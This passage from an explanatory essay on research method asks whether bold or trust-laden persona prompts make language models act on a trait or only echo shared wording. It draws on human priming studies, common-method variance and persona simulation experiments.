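Forty of the students then described Donald's traits in their own words. The table counts how many, out of ten in each group, chose mostly favorable or mostly unfavorable terms:

| Trait words in the first study | Mostly favorable | Mostly unfavorable | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "adventurous", "self-confident", "independent", "persistent" | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| "reckless", "conceited", "aloof", "stubborn" | 1 | 7 | 2 |
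| "obedient", "neat", "satirical", "grateful" | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| "disrespectful", "listless", "clumsy", "sly" | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The trait words changed the descriptions only when they could apply to Donald. Synonyms such as "daring" for "adventurous" made up 55% of the terms the students used, and the pattern remained when Higgins and colleagues dropped the original words from the analysis. In this report's terms, the main cause was therefore semantic overlap rather than lexical overlap.

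If models behave similarly, the word "bold" in a prompt could make the gamble look like an adventure instead of a mistake. The model might then accept the gamble without answering as a bold character or just repeating a word from the prompt.

The design also addressed a problem that persona experiments share. In an earlier study by Harold Kelley, students rated a new instructor more favorably when the experimenter had introduced him as "warm", but they may have been going along with the experimenter's opinion. Higgins and colleagues avoided this by hiding the trait words in a separate task, and only one of the nine students they questioned noticed any connection. A persona prompt resembles Kelley's introduction, though the crossword sentence in the chef example is closer to the hidden words.

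The 1977 study had only ten students in each group, so its result needs support from larger studies, and later ones have provided little. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated a related experiment from 1979, in which students unscrambled sentences, many of them hostile, and then judged an ambiguous character. The original difference was about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Across 22 laboratories and 5,610 participants, it was 0.08 points. On a second measure, ratings of ambiguous behavior, the difference was also 0.08 points but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The laboratories did not repeat the 1977 procedure, so their findings cast doubt on its result but do not directly refute it.

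Other kinds of social priming have replicated little better. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, found 70 close replications of 49 findings. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of the replications, and only 17% found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Priming of word recognition is much more reliable. Many experiments have confirmed that people recognize "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor", as *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* notes.

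Neither the early success nor the later failures transfer directly to language models. People bring settled tastes to the laboratory and soon forget a word from an earlier task, whereas a persona remains in the prompt while the model computes its answer. Researchers can also measure the resulting change in probability without relying on a few dozen students. The evidence for the second premise therefore has to come from models. The human experiments are more useful as a guide to design, particularly their comparison of trait words that fit the case with equally favorable words that don't.

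Whether the third premise holds depends on the experiment's controls. It holds if the experiment reports only the rise from 40% to 70%. It holds only in part if the experiment describes a trait without naming any action, as Bai and colleagues did for the surgical chair.

Even when all three premises hold, the critic has shown only that the result is poor evidence for a trait, not that the trait is absent. Suppose a reader thinks a trait effect and keyword priming are equally likely, and that either would produce a rise like this one with probability 0.8. After seeing the result, the reader should still consider them equally likely, because the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.

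A second task can change the odds in a way that more runs of the first task cannot. Suppose the same persona also makes a higher opening demand in a salary negotiation. If the probability of that is 0.6 under a trait effect and 0.1 under priming by "gamble", the odds become 6 to 1 in favor of the trait. All of these probabilities are invented.

### Traits and the conduct that defines them

A defender of the experiment can reply that the critic is asking for something impossible. Being bold partly means taking risks, so a researcher who removed the confound by cutting every connection in meaning to risk would no longer be describing boldness.

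This objection is right about meaning, and it rules out zero semantic overlap as a standard. But it also makes the original finding less interesting. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) discusses the same difficulty in leadership research. Most definitions of "leadership" imply that a leader achieves results, so a study linking good leadership to good results may do little more than restate the definition. Likewise, if accepting gambles is part of what "bold" means, a bold persona that accepts a gamble mainly shows that the model can apply the word's meaning.

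However, the definition connects boldness with risk in general rather than with specific acts such as turning over 20 cards, asking for a higher salary or paying a supplier before the goods arrive. A researcher can therefore keep the trait word and test conduct that the persona never describes. An experiment is needed to find out whether the model extends "bold" to those cases, because the definition doesn't settle it.

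A persona's trait need not carry over perfectly to new situations, because people's traits don't. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) cites research in which most of the variation in trait-related behavior occurs within a person, from one situation to the next, rather than between people. For example, a bold climber may be timid about money. A trait that fails to carry over to one task therefore doesn't refute a trait effect, especially if the task is very different from what the persona description covers.

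### Three claims about the bold persona

Much of the disagreement comes from using one result to support three different claims. The rise from 40% to 70% could be evidence that the prompt controls this choice, that it creates a disposition that generalizes, or that it reproduces a difference between bold and cautious people.

Shared wording barely weakens the claim that a persona prompt can control a model's choices. The researcher decides which persona the model receives, so the prompt causes the 30-point effect, whatever the mechanism. The overlap only limits how far the claim generalizes, since the effect may shrink if a developer renames the options.

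The shared wording weakens the second claim much more, because the gamble is the only choice the persona mentions. The 30 points are therefore very weak evidence about the salary negotiation or the supplier. The claim would have more support if acceptance were still 65% after removing "gamble" from the persona, although "bold" would remain close in meaning to the option. It would have even more support if the model turned more cards and demanded higher salaries.

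The third claim also needs data from people. Suppose people who describe themselves as bold accept the gamble 55% of the time and everyone else accepts it 45% of the time. The model's difference of 30 points is then three times the human one, an exaggeration that may arise because the prompt repeats the option's wording. Wording may also explain part of the human difference of 10 points, if the same people rated "I enjoy a gamble" before answering a question about a gamble.

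### Shared methods and meanings in human surveys

Psychologists call one version of this problem common-method variance, which is variation in scores that comes from how researchers measure something and not from the thing itself. It can make scores for two unrelated traits correlate when the same people answer both questionnaires in one sitting, on the same scale. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) reviews its causes, including priming by earlier questions. If an interviewer asks about particular features of a job and then asks how satisfied the worker is, the worker will probably answer with those features in mind.

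They report an estimate, based on 70 earlier studies, that such systematic errors may account for about 26% of the variation in a typical measure and about 41% in measures of attitudes. In other comparisons, one variable explained about 35% of the variation in another when the two shared a method, and about 11% when researchers controlled for the shared method. These figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.59 and 0.33.

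Podsakoff and colleagues use a formula that shows how this happens:

observed correlation = r√(t₁t₂) + s√(m₁m₂)

Here r is the true correlation between two traits, and t₁ and t₂ are the shares of each measure's variation that come from its trait. The correlation between the two methods is s, and m₁ and m₂ are the shares that come from method. For a typical attitude measure and a typical personality measure, s is 0.551 and the method shares are 0.407 and 0.247. If the traits are unrelated, r is 0 and the observed correlation is:

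0 + 0.551 × √(0.407 × 0.247) = 0.17

Two unrelated traits would thus appear weakly related. The error can also understate a relationship. With the same typical values, two perfectly related traits would have an observed correlation of only 0.52. Overlap in a persona experiment can also hide an effect when the shared word is in the option that the persona should reject, as "highway" was in the budget problem. In a later review, Podsakoff and others judged that the conditions for this kind of bias are common in several disciplines and that it is hard to fix.

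Researchers can't use these figures to correct the results of a persona experiment, because the figures describe correlations across many people who already have their own traits, whereas in a persona experiment the researcher assigns the persona. The comparison works better when a model fills in a questionnaire and then answers a similar question about its likely behavior, because both measures are then answers in the same format.

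Arnulf and colleagues asked whether the meaning of survey questions could predict the results before anyone answered. For example, someone who agrees strongly that today is Monday will agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and we would learn nothing about people from the correlation between those answers. The researchers used text-analysis programs to score the similarity of every pair of questions in several workplace surveys, then compared the scores with the correlations in real answers.

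| Survey | Respondents | Explained by similarity | After adding each question's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 255 | 53% | 68% |
| Several theories of leadership | 981 | 47% | 87% |
| Personality (five factors) | 5,332 | 0.4% | not reported |

The column on similarity alone is more informative. With scale membership added, the predicted average correlations between scales match the real ones exactly, but this happens automatically because the regression adjusts separately for each pair of scales. For one leadership scale, similarity alone predicted an average correlation of 0.42 with work outcomes, when the real figure was 0.16.

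The researchers also had to use leadership theory to decide which correlations should be negative, because the programs gave "It is raining" and "It is not raining" very similar scores. So the text alone predicted much of the pattern in the survey results, but not all of it. The programs analyzed English wording, although the respondents took the leadership survey in Norwegian.

This matters for the claim that personas reproduce human differences. The text programs, which have no supervisor or motivation, reproduced much of the pattern in people's answers about both. A language model could do the same from its knowledge of what the questions mean. *Measuring the menu, not the food* reports a related result for individuals, whose first four or five answers to the leadership survey allowed fairly precise predictions of the rest. A persona that paraphrases a few questionnaire answers gives a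 model a similar basis for predicting the others.

The personality questionnaire is an important exception, because similarity in meaning explained almost none (0.4%) of its correlations. Arnulf and colleagues expected this because it was designed with more varied questions. If a model reproduced those correlations, the result would be harder to dismiss. However, newer programs might find connections in meaning that the 2014 ones missed, so the 0.4% figure may not hold for a current language model.

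### A trait effect that depends on the context

Shared wording can easily produce the same average difference as a trait, because it only has to make one option more likely. Combining the trait with a context allows a more specific prediction. Suppose the model sometimes gambles its own money and sometimes gambles money set aside for a friend's rent. A researcher might predict, ideally from data on people, that boldness affects the choice much less when someone else would bear the loss.

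| Prompt | Own money | Friend's rent |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 40% | 35% |
| Bold persona, if the word "gamble" adds a constant push | 70% | 65% |
| Bold persona, if the trait depends on the context | 70% | 45% |

The constant push is the 1.25 in log-odds from the original example. It multiplies the odds by 3.5 in both columns, because both use the same persona and the same wording for the option. In the last row, the persona adds 1.25 to the log-odds with the model's own money but only 0.42 with the rent. The difference, 0.83, is the interaction between trait and context.

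Harry and Feng applied this stricter kind of test to a published survey of 829 Black adults in the United States. Each respondent saw one of four clinical trial advertisements, emphasizing science, community benefit, blood pressure or payment, and rated it in three ways, such as how appealing it was. No theme did significantly better overall. But people who trusted the healthcare system and people who distrusted it both tended to respond less favorably to the blood-pressure theme than people in between did. The six interactions, one for each of these two groups on each rating, were all negative, but only some were statistically significant.

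The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer as 6,632 simulated respondents. When the persona stated the level of trust, the model matched the direction of five of the six interactions, compared with an average of three for guessing. When the prompt also contained one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme, the model matched none. Harry and Feng had designed a third version to do better, in which the situation selected an identity such as "Medical Skeptic" for the model to act out, but with this version the model matched only two.

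The average effect of trust alone would have made the results look much better. When the prompt stated the trait, appeal ratings were close to 2 for distrust, 3 for neutral and 4 for trust, whatever the advertisement. An experiment that tested only whether distrust lowers ratings would have counted this as a success, even though the model could have produced these ratings simply by matching "distrust" with a low number.

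Word association could also produce an interaction. Harry and Feng point out that a model can link a stated trait to the text of an advertisement without representing anything else about the person. For example, distrust of healthcare is closer in meaning to an advertisement about blood pressure than to one about payment, so the word could lower one rating more than the other. The same could happen with the gamble if "rent" and "friend" suggest responsibility strongly enough to offset "bold". An interaction rules out a repeated word shifting every choice by the same amount, but not leakage that varies with the context.

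The sudden drop from five matches to none makes a stable trait effect unlikely. The count of five also fell to two or three when the researchers compared the blood-pressure theme with all the themes pooled instead of with the science theme. Counting directions is crude because a tiny interaction counts as much as a large one.

Harry and Feng argue that a fixed persona faces a further limit, however detailed it is. In their proof, the model's answer depends only on the persona, the context and random noise. If the persona contains no information about how a person differs from others of the same type in a given situation, the answer can't track those differences. The proof doesn't rule out a fixed persona reproducing what bold people typically do in each context. Its assumption that the persona lacks this information also fails if someone builds the persona from the person's own behavior across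 situations.

A test on 1,667 Reddit users fits this account but does not confirm it. In the users' real posts, stable differences between people explained about 1% of the variation in five personality traits. When Claude Haiku 4.5 gave ratings as simulated versions of these users, the share was 91% with a fixed persona and 80% when the prompt also mentioned the context, so the simulated people were far too consistent. Ratings from fixed personas had a correlation of only about 0.03 with each user's specific departures. The correlation was no higher for the researchers' own design, so the test couldn't show that this design solves the problem.

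Arnulf and colleagues propose comparing survey results with what meaning alone predicts instead of with zero, and a better test of the bold persona would start there. A researcher could estimate how closely the persona matches each version of the gamble, predict acceptance from those scores, and look for a pattern that the scores don't predict. The test is most useful where association and character predict different results. For example, ratings dip at both ends of the trust scale, whereas a simple link between trust and approval would make them rise steadily.

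Rewording provides another check. If acceptance stays near 45% when "a friend's rent" becomes "cash you are holding for somebody else", and when a paraphrase replaces "bold", no single pair of words can explain the interaction. Broader associations could still explain it, since a language model learned what "bold" means from the words that appear around it in text. Knowing what bold people do across many situations may consist largely of such associations, so it would then be useful to test how far the pattern extends to new choices.
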